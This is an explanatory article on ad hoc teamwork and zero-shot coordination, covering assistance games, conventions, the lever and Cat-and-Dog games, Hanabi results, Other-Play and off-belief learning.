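# Ad hoc teamwork and assistance games: helping partners without prior coordination

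## The problem of working with an unfamiliar partner

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent (a program or robot that chooses its own actions) that works well with partners without having trained or coordinated with them beforehand. The partners may be other programs, robots from another manufacturer, or people. The agent has to adapt to behaviour that its designers did not choose.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that helps a person build a house in Minecraft, the block-building video game. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too high, the person breaks a single block, and the assistant then breaks the other surplus blocks itself. At the start, the assistant does not know the person's goal, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. It also needs some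 expectation of how a person who wants lower walls behaves. A broken block is evidence about the height of a wall only if people tend to break blocks that are in the wrong place. Someone might also break the same block to make a window, or by accident.

These two unknowns, what the person wants and how the person's actions express it, also arise in household robotics. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot helper that sees a person take two forks from a cabinet. The robot infers that the person is setting two places but cannot tell whether they are for the dining table or the coffee table, so it hands the person two plates instead of guessing where to put them. To infer the goal, it runs a planner that predicts the person's next steps under each candidate goal, and it drops any goal whose predicted plan does not contain the action the person took. The inference therefore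 depends on how accurately the planner predicts the person's behavior, and somebody who fetches things in an odd order could lead the robot to drop the right goal.

### The 2010 challenge

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of cooperation among language models, traces the field of ad hoc teamwork to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005, and its formal definition to *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* by Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010). The 2010 paper challenged other researchers to create an agent that could "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every team member can contribute. In its opening example, a cyclist falls badly in a park in a foreign country and several strangers run to help. They all want the same thing, but nobody knows who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who runs fast, and they do not all share a language.

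They also proposed a way to compare two candidate agents. It needs a pool of possible teammates, each competent enough to belong to some team that can reach a minimum score. The tester draws a task and a team that can do it, removes one member at random, and records how the team scores with each candidate in the empty place. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool and that kind of task. Somebody has to choose the pool, and a different choice could reverse the ranking.

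### Three assumptions and four subtasks

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) characterises ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over teammates, and a common objective. When the survey was written, Google Scholar listed 464 papers containing the phrase "ad hoc teamwork".

No prior coordination means that the agent and its teammates cannot train together or agree on roles or signals in advance. The agent may still bring general knowledge. For example, in a casual soccer match among strangers, a player can guess that a fast teammate will make a good striker.

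The agent has no control over its teammates in the sense that it cannot change how they make decisions, but it can still influence what they do. Stone and colleagues report a small model in which two players, a teacher and a learner, take turns on three slot machines, and the winnings of both count equally. The teacher knows which machine pays best. The learner can use only the two worse machines, and always picks whichever has paid more on average so far. A teacher playing alone would use the best machine every time. When the learner is watching, the teacher may do better to give up some winnings and play one of the worse machines, so that the learner finds out what that machine pays. This changes the information the learner uses to choose a machine, while its rule for choosing stays the same.

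A common objective means that everyone is trying to complete the same task. Members may also have their own incentives, such as a striker's bonus for goals scored, as long as these do not conflict with the shared task.

Mirsky and colleagues then divide the agent's work into four subtasks:

- It needs a way to represent what it knows about the environment, its own abilities and the teammates it might meet.
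- It has to model the teammates it actually has, for example by sorting them into types.
- It has to select actions in the light of that model.
- It has to adapt when new information arrives about the teammates, the environment or the objective.

Much of the research addresses only some of these. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2022) divides the problem into identifying the team's task, identifying how the teammates are doing it, and planning accordingly. It treats the unknown goal as a separate part of the problem, which the survey's list does not.

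### Two neighbouring problems

In ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, a designer trains a whole team together by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. In ad hoc teamwork, the designer controls only one agent, which has to work with whatever teammates it meets (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026, *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*).

Zero-shot coordination is more closely related to ad hoc teamwork. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked which learning rule several designers should all adopt so that their agents cooperate well on first meeting, if the designers can't consult each other about their agents' strategies. Their example was self-driving cars from different firms meeting in traffic. The agents have no time to learn about each other during play, which ad hoc teamwork usually allows, but each can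 rely on its partner's designer having tried to solve the same problem. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction, in which zero-shot partners are trained with the same algorithm and ad hoc partners may be trained with any algorithm.

Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination can have different right answers. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show this in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, using a game that Hu and colleagues devised. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they receive nothing. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers, and which one they settle on is down to chance.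 If an ad hoc agent has to join a population of such agents, spread evenly over the nine levers, it can do no better than pull one of the nine, for an expected payoff of 1/9, or about 0.11. The tenth lever would earn it nothing, since nobody in that population pulls it. Two zero-shot agents should both pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can single out without an agreement, and they receive 0.9 every time.

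Researchers disagree about whether zero-shot coordination belongs to ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as a special case in which all agents receive identical rewards, while Ribeiro and colleagues place it outside the field. The assumption a method makes about its partner matters more than the label. People do not learn by the method's rule, so a zero-shot method's success with agents trained the same way does not establish that it will work with people.

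### The goal is usually known

Both lines of research have mostly assumed that the agent knows the goal. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that early work on ad hoc teamwork assumed that the agent knew the task. Puig and colleagues find the same assumption in many studies of robot assistance and in most benchmarks for collaboration with people. Taylor-Davies and colleagues note that the definition of ad hoc teamwork allows agents to have separate rewards, but the vast majority of studies use one reward shared by the whole team. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) accordingly describes ad hoc teamwork as, in large part, the problem of quickly inferring a new teammate's characteristics.

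Team members can share a reward without all knowing what it is. In the usual ad hoc teamwork experiment, however, the agent trains on the same task it is tested on, and only the partner is new. The results therefore measure how well an agent copes with unfamiliar behaviour when it already knows what counts as success. The Minecraft assistant would be in this position if it had the plan of the house and only needed to predict which wall the person would build next. In an assistance game, only the human knows what the shared reward depends on, so the assistant would not have the plan.

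### Policies, returns and cross-play

A little notation makes the later results easier to state. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations. If the agent follows π₁ and its partner follows π₂, their joint return J(π₁, π₂) is the total reward the pair can expect:

J(π₁, π₂) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the shared rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A best response to π₂ is a policy π that maximizes J(π, π₂), so it depends on the partner. In the lever game, the best response to a partner who pulls the third lever is to pull the third lever, but that policy earns nothing with a partner who pulls any other lever.

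*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, defines an agent's score as its average joint return with a set of teammates it did not train with. An agent can have a low average because it is poor or because its teammates are too weak for any partner to do well. The library therefore divides the return with each teammate by the return of a best response to that teammate. In large games nobody can compute an exact best response, so for most teammates the library uses the highest return that any of its trained agents achieved. In the accompanying experiments, training a new agent from scratch against a teammate often underestimated the return a partner could achieve, which makes the agent under test look better than it is.

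Two further measures separate skill from familiarity. A self-play score is the return of a team whose members trained together. For a cross-play score, researchers take two teams that trained separately, A and B, and exchange partners. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write it as the average over the two mixed teams:

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

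Self-play tests agents with the partners they trained with, while cross-play tests them with partners from separately trained teams. The gap between the two scores measures how much of a team's success depends on habits that only its members share. In the lever game, agents trained in self-play score 1 with their own partners and about 0.11 on average with strangers trained the same way.

"Trained separately" usually means running the same code again from a different random starting point, which is an easier test than pairing agents from designers who never met. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut inflates scores. They built versions of one zero-shot method that differed in details such as network architecture and learning-rate schedule, kept the eleven that played competently, and trained each eight times. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and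 4.85 with partners from other versions, no meaningful difference. This supports the usual practice, but the evidence comes from one method in one game.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Much of the evidence on unfamiliar partners comes from two games. One is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, which Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked from 1 to 5. Players try to build one stack per colour in ascending order, and each card they place earns a point, so the maximum score is 25, though some shuffles make that impossible. Players can see their partners' cards but not their own.

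On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint, and gets one back by discarding a card or completing a stack. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses a life, and after three such mistakes the game ends with a score of 0. Some older studies instead counted the cards placed before the third mistake, so their figures are not directly comparable. Averages under the official rule can also be misleading, because a pair that averages 12 may score around 12 in every game, or 24 in half its games and 0 in the other half.

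The tokens allow at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify all 25 needed cards outright, so players infer meaning from which hint a partner chooses. If a partner uses a token to point at a single card, that card is probably ready to play. Strangers who interpret hints differently lose lives quickly.

Overcooked hides much less from its players. Carroll, Shah and colleagues simplified this commercial video game, in which cooks share a kitchen, for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In their two-player version, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, plate it and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. A game in their experiments lasts 400 time steps. The maximum score is not known, and scores are comparable only within the same kitchen.

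Carroll and colleagues used five kitchens that recur throughout later research. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they have to move around a loop without blocking one another. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to different parts of the job. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup without the other's help. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is less obvious than carrying them around it but works better.

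In one example, two cooks with the same known goal can still fail to coordinate. One soup is ready to serve, and another pot still needs an onion. The kitchen's layout makes it better for the human to add the onion and the AI to serve the soup. However, the human is standing near the plates and seems about to fetch one. An AI that expects the human to play optimally will assume that the human will turn round for the onion, so it will keep heading for a plate itself. Both cooks then go for plates, and neither adds the onion.

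## Why agents trained together fail with strangers

Two agents that train together can score highly by settling on habits that no outsider could guess. Philosophers and game theorists call such habits conventions. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), the best-known account of them, starts from coordination problems. Suppose two people are on the phone and the call drops. The call resumes only if one rings back while the other waits. It matters little who does which, but each has to guess what the other will do.

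The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition in full. A regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if five conditions hold, and if it is common knowledge that they hold (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

- Everyone conforms to the regularity.
- Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
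- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do.
- Some other, incompatible regularity exists, and everyone would prefer that all conform to that one, provided that at least all but one did.

Driving on the right in the United States meets all five conditions. The fourth makes a convention stable, since nobody gains by being the only exception, and the fifth makes it arbitrary, since driving on the left would have worked too.

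*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this as arguably still the received view in philosophy, though nearly every clause is disputed. One objection relevant to machines, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes from Tyler Burge. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge held that their language is still conventional, because they could have learned a different one with similar effort, whether or not they know it. Similarly, training can give two neural networks matching habits without either of them representing the alternatives, let alone sharing common knowledge of them. Bard and colleagues accordingly use "convention" more loosely in their work on Hanabi, to mean the parts of a policy that depend on one another, such as when to give a hint and how to respond to it.

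People who share no convention often coordinate anyway. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet someone in New York City if they could not communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. This is a focal point, a choice that stands out and that each person can expect the other to notice. Lewis adds that a focal point need not be good and "could be uniquely bad". Once two people have succeeded, whatever worked stands out the next time, and a convention can grow from such precedents.

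### What self-play does with ten levers

In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, two agents each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers earns 1 point, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. Suppose the agents begin by pulling at random and repeat whatever earns a reward. If they happen to match on the fourth lever early on, each pulls it a little more often, which makes it a better choice for the other. Soon both pull it every time and score 1. Another pair, starting from a different random seed, may settle on the seventh lever, also by chance.

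Now exchange partners between two such pairs. The chance that both agents learned to pull, say, the fourth lever is 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81. They could equally match on any of the other eight, so the expected score is

XP = 9 × 1/81 × 1 = 1/9 ≈ 0.11

The tenth lever is a focal point for strangers because it is, in Lewis's phrase, uniquely bad. A pair trained to maximise its own score should never choose it, so more thorough self-play training does not help. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 random seeds, the self-play agents earned the full point in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

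Two people might do better than 0.9. If the levers stood in a row, both might pull the first one and earn the full point. Hu and colleagues exclude such solutions by assuming that the players share no names or positions for the levers. They share only the structure of the game, meaning which actions lead to which rewards.

### Hanabi with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Hanabi allows far more conventions than ten levers do. In 2019, Bard and colleagues tested ten agents from independent runs of an actor-critic reinforcement learning method, along with the best agent from another method, Rainbow. In two-player games, each agent scored 20 or more out of 25 with a copy of itself. When the researchers paired the agents with one another for 1,000 games per pairing, scores fell sharply, and some agents scored essentially zero with every partner except their own copy.

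These agents fail together because they learned different meanings for colour hints. One actor-critic agent used colour hints to mean that its partner could discard its fourth card, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. Hu and colleagues later found a similar clash between two agents of a different kind. One hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other responded to that hint by playing its second card.

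Rainbow runs, by contrast, all arrived at nearly the same strategy, mostly hinting ranks to mark the newest card as playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that the agent's very short memory left it few strategies to choose from. Such agents should cooperate well with each other, but *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* (2023) reports that Rainbow agents failed to cooperate with agents that used other strategies. Hand-written programs can fail just as badly with unfamiliar partners. Bard and colleagues paired their agents with SmartBot, a rule-based player designed for partners that follow the same rules. SmartBot crashed because the learned agents made moves that its rules treated as impossible, and after simple fixes the pair scored zero.

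Self-play scores approached the maximum. The best learned two-player agent in the 2019 comparison averaged 23.92. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that SPARTA, a method that adds search during play to already trained agents, averaged 24.61 and got a perfect score in about three-quarters of games. High self-play scores did not carry over to play with strangers. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then one of the strongest learning methods for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with one another.

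### Cat and Dog

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, reduced the problem to a game with a single signal. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. A barrier hides it from Bob. Alice has three kinds of move:

- She can leave, which ends the game with 1 point for the pair.
- She can remove the barrier, which costs the pair 5 points.
- She can signal with a light bulb, on or off, for free.

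If Alice has not left, Bob can either leave for 0.5 points or guess the animal, scoring 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet and guesses correctly, and the pair nets 10 − 5 = 5. If she uses the bulb instead, the result depends on whether Bob reads it as she intended. Let q be the probability that he does, and suppose that he always guesses. Signalling is then worth

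10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

This exceeds 5 only when q is greater than 0.75, so Alice is justified in using the bulb only if she thinks that more than three quarters of the partners she might meet use her code. Partners who trained together have q = 1 and earn 10 points every time. But nothing in the game favours "on means cat" over "on means dog", so about half of separately trained agents adopt each code. With a stranger from that population, q is 0.5 and signalling is worth 0. If Bob is cautious and knows that he cannot read the bulb, he will leave for 0.5. Both results are worse than the 1 point Alice would get by leaving at once.

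Hu and colleagues trained ten self-play agents on this game and paired them with one another. About half the pairings scored 10, and the rest scored −10. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that language models make a similar mistake, often using the bulb without an agreed code.

Removing the barrier is an example of grounded play, in which agents rely only on the literal information in each other's actions. Bob can then see whether the animal is a cat or a dog, whatever Alice's habits are. The pair earns 5 points instead of the 10 it could have earned with a shared code, but Alice can play with any Bob who looks at the animal.

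### Other-Play: training with relabelled partners

Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint return J(π¹, π²). Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes what the first agent trains against. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of renaming its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine better levers is a symmetry. In Hanabi, any reshuffling of the five colours is one, which gives 120 in all. If φ is such a renaming and φ(π²) is the second agent's policy after renaming, Other-Play looks for

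π* = arg max E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where E is the average over all the symmetries, each equally likely.

The training program randomly renames the colours for each agent at the start of every game, so one agent's red cards may appear to the other as blue. The learning method still updates the agents' policies from their shared score as usual. A rule such as "a red hint means play your first card" now fails most of the time because the partner sees the hint as a different colour, while a rule that treats all colours alike still works.

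The lever game shows what the new objective rewards. Suppose an agent pulls the tenth lever with probability w and one of the nine better levers otherwise. Its relabelled partner also pulls the tenth with probability w, since no symmetry moves that lever, and spreads its other choices evenly over the nine. The expected score is

0.9w² + (1 − w)²/9

This is highest at w = 1, where it equals 0.9. An agent that always pulls the fourth lever gets only 1/9. That agent would have scored 1 in self-play, so Other-Play in effect brings the cross-play result into training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Other-Play agents settled on the tenth lever and scored 0.9 both in training and with strangers. The method would also lead Alice to remove the barrier in Cat and Dog, provided the designer lists the bulb's two states as interchangeable.

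In Hanabi, adding Other-Play to SAD raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left self-play almost unchanged. A simpler addition, training the agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, did slightly better without Other-Play. It scored 17.65, perhaps because it encouraged the agents to act on the information they had about their cards. Combining the two additions raised the score to 22.07. Much of the improvement in this experiment therefore did not depend on symmetry.

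Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, without being told anything about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting the cards placed before any third mistake, which ends the game. That happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. In comparisons of games with the same shuffled deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20, worse in 3 and the same in 2.

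The sample is small, but it shows that cross-play can be a misleading substitute for tests with people. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, and that score alone would have suggested that it was a reasonable partner for anyone.

Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on telling symmetric things apart. One agent in the experiment used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that still works when the colours are reshuffled. Codes based on rank also survive, since a 1 must be played before a 2 and ranks are therefore not interchangeable. Hu and colleagues found in 2021 that Other-Play agents in Hanabi consistently settled on rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. These agents averaged 22.81 with another agent of that kind and 4.05 with one trained to favour colour hints.

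### Several best answers

Treutlein and colleagues showed that designers who all use Other-Play can arrive at incompatible policies even when every training run succeeds, contrary to the assumption behind the method. They first formalized the original problem as the label-free coordination problem, in which each designer receives a copy of the same game with its labels shuffled at random. All the designers use the same learning algorithm, and each trains a full team and keeps one agent from it. The algorithm's score is what these agents earn together in the original game.

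Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. Matching earns 1 point and failing to match loses 1, and after the first round each player sees what the other did. With no labels to go by, both players have to choose at random in the first round, so they match half the time and expect 0 points. If they failed to match, they choose at random again. If they matched, they have something to build on, and two rules work equally well. They can both repeat their choice, or both switch to the other lever. Either way they are certain to match again, so each rule has an expected total of

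0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

Both rules are optimal under Other-Play, so training may produce either. If one designer's agent repeats and another's switches, they always fail to coordinate after a first-round success, and the expected total becomes −0.5. If each rule results from half of all training runs, the average over random pairings is 0. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for the basic version of Other-Play in Hanabi may have the same cause. If so, better optimisation would not close the gap.

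To fix this, Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, scores them with the same tie-breaking function, and keeps the one with the highest score. The function must give the same score however the labels are shuffled, so the program first rewrites each record of play in a neutral form that keeps only the pattern of repetitions. A neural network with fixed random weights then converts each record to a number, and the average of these numbers is the policy's score. The scores are arbitrary, but they give every designer the same ranking. Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play with tie-breaking is an optimal solution to the label-free problem. In tests on two small games, its cross-play score was close to the best possible when each designer chose from up to 32 policies.

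They also concluded that this success counts against their formalisation of the problem, because designers who share a table of random weights have agreed on an arbitrary convention in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. They proposed instead that designers be allowed to share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds, and acknowledged that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

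Some ties have a natural solution. Two people who had just matched would probably both repeat their choices because, as Lewis argues, a choice that has worked before stands out. A tie-breaking rule could reflect this by favouring policies in which successive actions resemble each other. But the rewards of the two-round game do not include this human preference for precedent.

Treutlein and colleagues also describe a game in which better tie-breaking does not help. One of the two players has an extra task at the end, which makes the players distinguishable. Every optimal Other-Play policy uses this difference to decide which player changes levers after a failed first round. This choice is arbitrary, and it would be more sensible for both players to choose at random again, but Other-Play never learns to do so because choosing at random scores lower for agents trained together.

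### Off-belief learning: reading the past literally

Hu and colleagues took a different approach in 2021, called off-belief learning. A convention needs one player to act in a certain way and another to draw a conclusion from that action, and off-belief learning controls the conclusions. It starts from a fixed base policy, π₀, and trains a new policy, π₁, on two incompatible assumptions. The agent interprets the past as if everyone had been following π₀ and plans ahead as if everyone will follow π₁.

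Let h stand for what the agent has observed so far, including its partner's actions. The value of taking action a is

Q(a | h) = E[r(s, a) + V(s′)]

Here s is a possible true state of the game, drawn from the probabilities that would hold if π₀ had produced the history h. r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and V is the team's expected return if everyone follows π₁ from then on. The new policy gives higher probability to actions with higher values.

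The usual base policy chooses actions at random. A random player is equally likely to take any action whatever it can see, so its choice reveals nothing about what it knows. An agent that interprets its partner's hints as random choices therefore learns only their literal content. If a partner in Hanabi points out a green card, the agent learns that the card is green. It does not conclude that the card is playable, as it might if it expected its partner to hint only at playable cards.

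In Cat and Dog, the method works backwards from Bob's decision:

1. Bob sees that the light is on. If Alice acts at random, the light is equally likely with either animal, so a guess is worth 0 and leaving is worth 0.5. He leaves.
2. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob can see the animal. He guesses correctly and earns 10.
3. Alice expects Bob to respond in this way, so signalling is worth 0.5 to her, leaving is worth 1 and removing the barrier is worth 5. She removes the barrier.

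An agent trained only to be the best partner for a random player would not find this solution. In Alice's role, it would expect Bob to act at random even if it gave up reward to let him see the animal, so it would leave. Off-belief learning avoids this because it treats the partner as random only when interpreting what has already happened.

Hanabi is too large for a program to calculate these values exactly. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the belief model, to predict a player's hidden cards from the history of a game between random players. At each training step, the program draws an imaginary hand from the belief model, carries out the agent's action with that hand in place of the real one, and simulates the partner's reply. The agent learns from the result. A partner's private code would refer to the real hand, so following it would earn the agent nothing in the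 imagined game.

Hu and colleagues proved that the method has exactly one solution for a given base policy and a fixed amount of randomness in action choice. Separate runs should therefore arrive at the same policy, apart from training errors, and the designer does not have to list any symmetries.

The proof covers only games in which players take turns. In a game with a single simultaneous move, there are no earlier actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest having the players move one after the other, with the first move hidden from the second player. This makes the solution unique again, but not necessarily good. In the ten-lever game, the second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random. Each of the nine better levers then has an expected value of 0.1, against 0.09 for the tenth, so the second player chooses evenly among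 the nine. The first player can do no better than to choose one of the nine too, which gives the pair an expected score of 1/9. Off-belief learning stops agents from reading too much into each other's actions, but unlike Other-Play, it does not direct them to the option that stands out.

Purely literal play also wastes information, because a sensible partner usually hints for a reason, even if it follows no particular code. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, using the level 1 policy as the base for level 2 and so on, so that each level adds a step of reasoning about why the partner acted as it did. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as those of a competent, literal player. If its partner passes up a move that looked useful, it infers that the partner probably knows something that makes the move less useful.

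The table gives average two-player Hanabi scores from the 2021 experiments. The last column shows scores with a stand-in for human partners, an agent that Hu and colleagues trained to copy moves from recorded human games.

| Training method | With itself | With separately trained agents | With the human stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
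| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents had different network designs, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the rest. At level 1, self-play and cross-play scores are almost equal, as the theory predicts, and literal play alone is enough to score nearly 21 in Hanabi. The level 1 agents play cautiously, and more than 60% of the cards they put down are ones whose colour and rank they know for certain.

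*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures more directly how literal these agents are. For each card an agent plays, it calculates the chance of a mistake from the hints and visible cards alone, then compares the average with how often the agent's plays fail. At level 1, the agent fails 1.6 percentage points less often than this calculation predicts. At level 5, a later addition to the series, the difference is 21.7 points, and it is larger still among players on one online Hanabi site. The higher levels evidently reintroduce a good deal of inference from what partners choose to do.

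With the human stand-in, most of the improvement comes by level 2. The stand-in's own limited skill probably restricts what any partner could achieve with it, since a team of its copies averaged only 17.46 in three-player games. The higher levels also increasingly favour one style of play. From level 2 to level 4, the average score with the agent that favours colour hints rose from 18.74 to 21.78, while the score with an agent that relies on rank hints fell from 15.99 to 14.46. Off-belief agents are compatible with each other because they learn a unique solution, but they can still play better with some strangers than with others.

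### The cost of ignoring conventions

Literal play can lower scores even in a single game. In Hanabi, level 1 agents score about 3 points less with their own copies than level 4 agents do. The loss is larger when partners meet repeatedly. Suppose Alice and Bob play twenty rounds of Cat and Dog, with a new animal each time, and both see the result of every round. If Alice always removes the barrier, they earn 20 × 5 = 100 points. If she uses the bulb from the start and Bob guesses, their expected score in the first round is 0, but they then know whether their codes agree. If not, Bob can reverse his reading while Alice keeps her code. They then earn 10 points in each of the remaining nineteen rounds, for an expected total of 190. Even over three rounds, they would expect to score more by forming a convention than by avoiding one.

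A level 1 off-belief agent in Bob's place would never learn that "on" means "cat". It interprets every flash of the bulb as a random act, so after nineteen rounds in which "on" went with "cat", it would be as uncertain as it was in the first. Higher levels do not solve the problem, because each interprets its partner's actions as if they came from the policy one level down, which was fixed before the two met. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that people commonly adapt to each other and introduce conventions in the middle of a game, and that agents will need fundamentally new methods to do the same.

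Other-Play does not have this limit in principle. In the two-round lever game, its agents use a lucky match in the first round to coordinate in the second, forming a small convention during play. They can still fail with a stranger who has learned to use the same match differently.

The same problem would arise with a Minecraft assistant. A person who notices that breaking one surplus block prompts the assistant to clear the rest may start breaking single blocks to request this. An assistant that took every action literally would see only one missing block each time, however often the person repeated the signal.

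## The conventions people use and how agents learn them

Experienced Hanabi players often play a card as soon as a partner points out its colour, without knowing its rank. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, introduced the measure of such play that Fukushima and Puphal applied to off-belief agents. It compares how often cards fail with how often they should fail on literal information alone:

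convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

The prediction for each card comes from counting. Suppose a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. After the player crosses off every copy in view, eight possibilities remain for the card: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the blue 2 and 5, plus two blue 4s. Three of the eight would fit, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%.

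Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what has happened in the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a gap means that the partner's choices carried extra information. The pair need not share a code, since a partner who simply prefers to hint playable cards also produces a gap, of up to 15.5 percentage points in simulations. A gap of zero doesn't rule out extra information, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to fit has a gap of exactly zero, whatever the partner is trying to convey.

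The table compares off-belief agents, each playing with a copy of itself, with people in 425 public games from the website hanab.live.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
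| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

By the literal standard, people play riskier cards than any of the agents, and nearly 95% of those cards fit. But Level 5 agents average 24.16 points a game, while the human games average 18.52, so a larger gap does not mean better play.

These players do not represent people in general, because the hanab.live community publishes a system of conventions and teaches it to newcomers. Fukushima and Puphal looked at pairs who had played only one recorded game together and whose members each appeared in at most two games. Even these pairs had a gap of +22.1 percentage points, probably because they had learned the same system before they met. The gap might be much smaller for two people who had only read the rules.

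### Hints about other cards

In common situations, people and agents behave similarly. When a level 5 agent plays a card right after its partner hints the card's colour, the literal chance of failure averages 41.1%, but only 0.8% of these plays fail. The gap is 40.3 percentage points for the agents and 40.9 for people, so both evidently treat a colour hint as a request to play the card. In situations that people and agents handle similarly, people are not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

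The human advantage lies mostly in hints that point to one card to convey information about another. The hanab.live community teaches one such convention, the finesse. Suppose every stack is empty and a player points out a 2. Nobody can play a 2 yet, so under a rule like this the partner may infer that the matching 1 is in an agreed position in their own hand, and play it without a direct hint.

Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which a person played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint about a different card. Based on literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Across all plays of a card after a colour hint about another card, people fail 61.3 percentage points less often than literal information predicts, compared with 13.7 points for level 5 agents. After rank hints, the differences are 41.1 and 10.3 points. Such plays make up about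 4% of the cards people play and less than 0.5% of those level 5 agents play.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce a finesse. An agent that interprets hints as coming from the level below has no reason to make such a play if agents at that level never hint at one card to get another played, and adding levels does not change this. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

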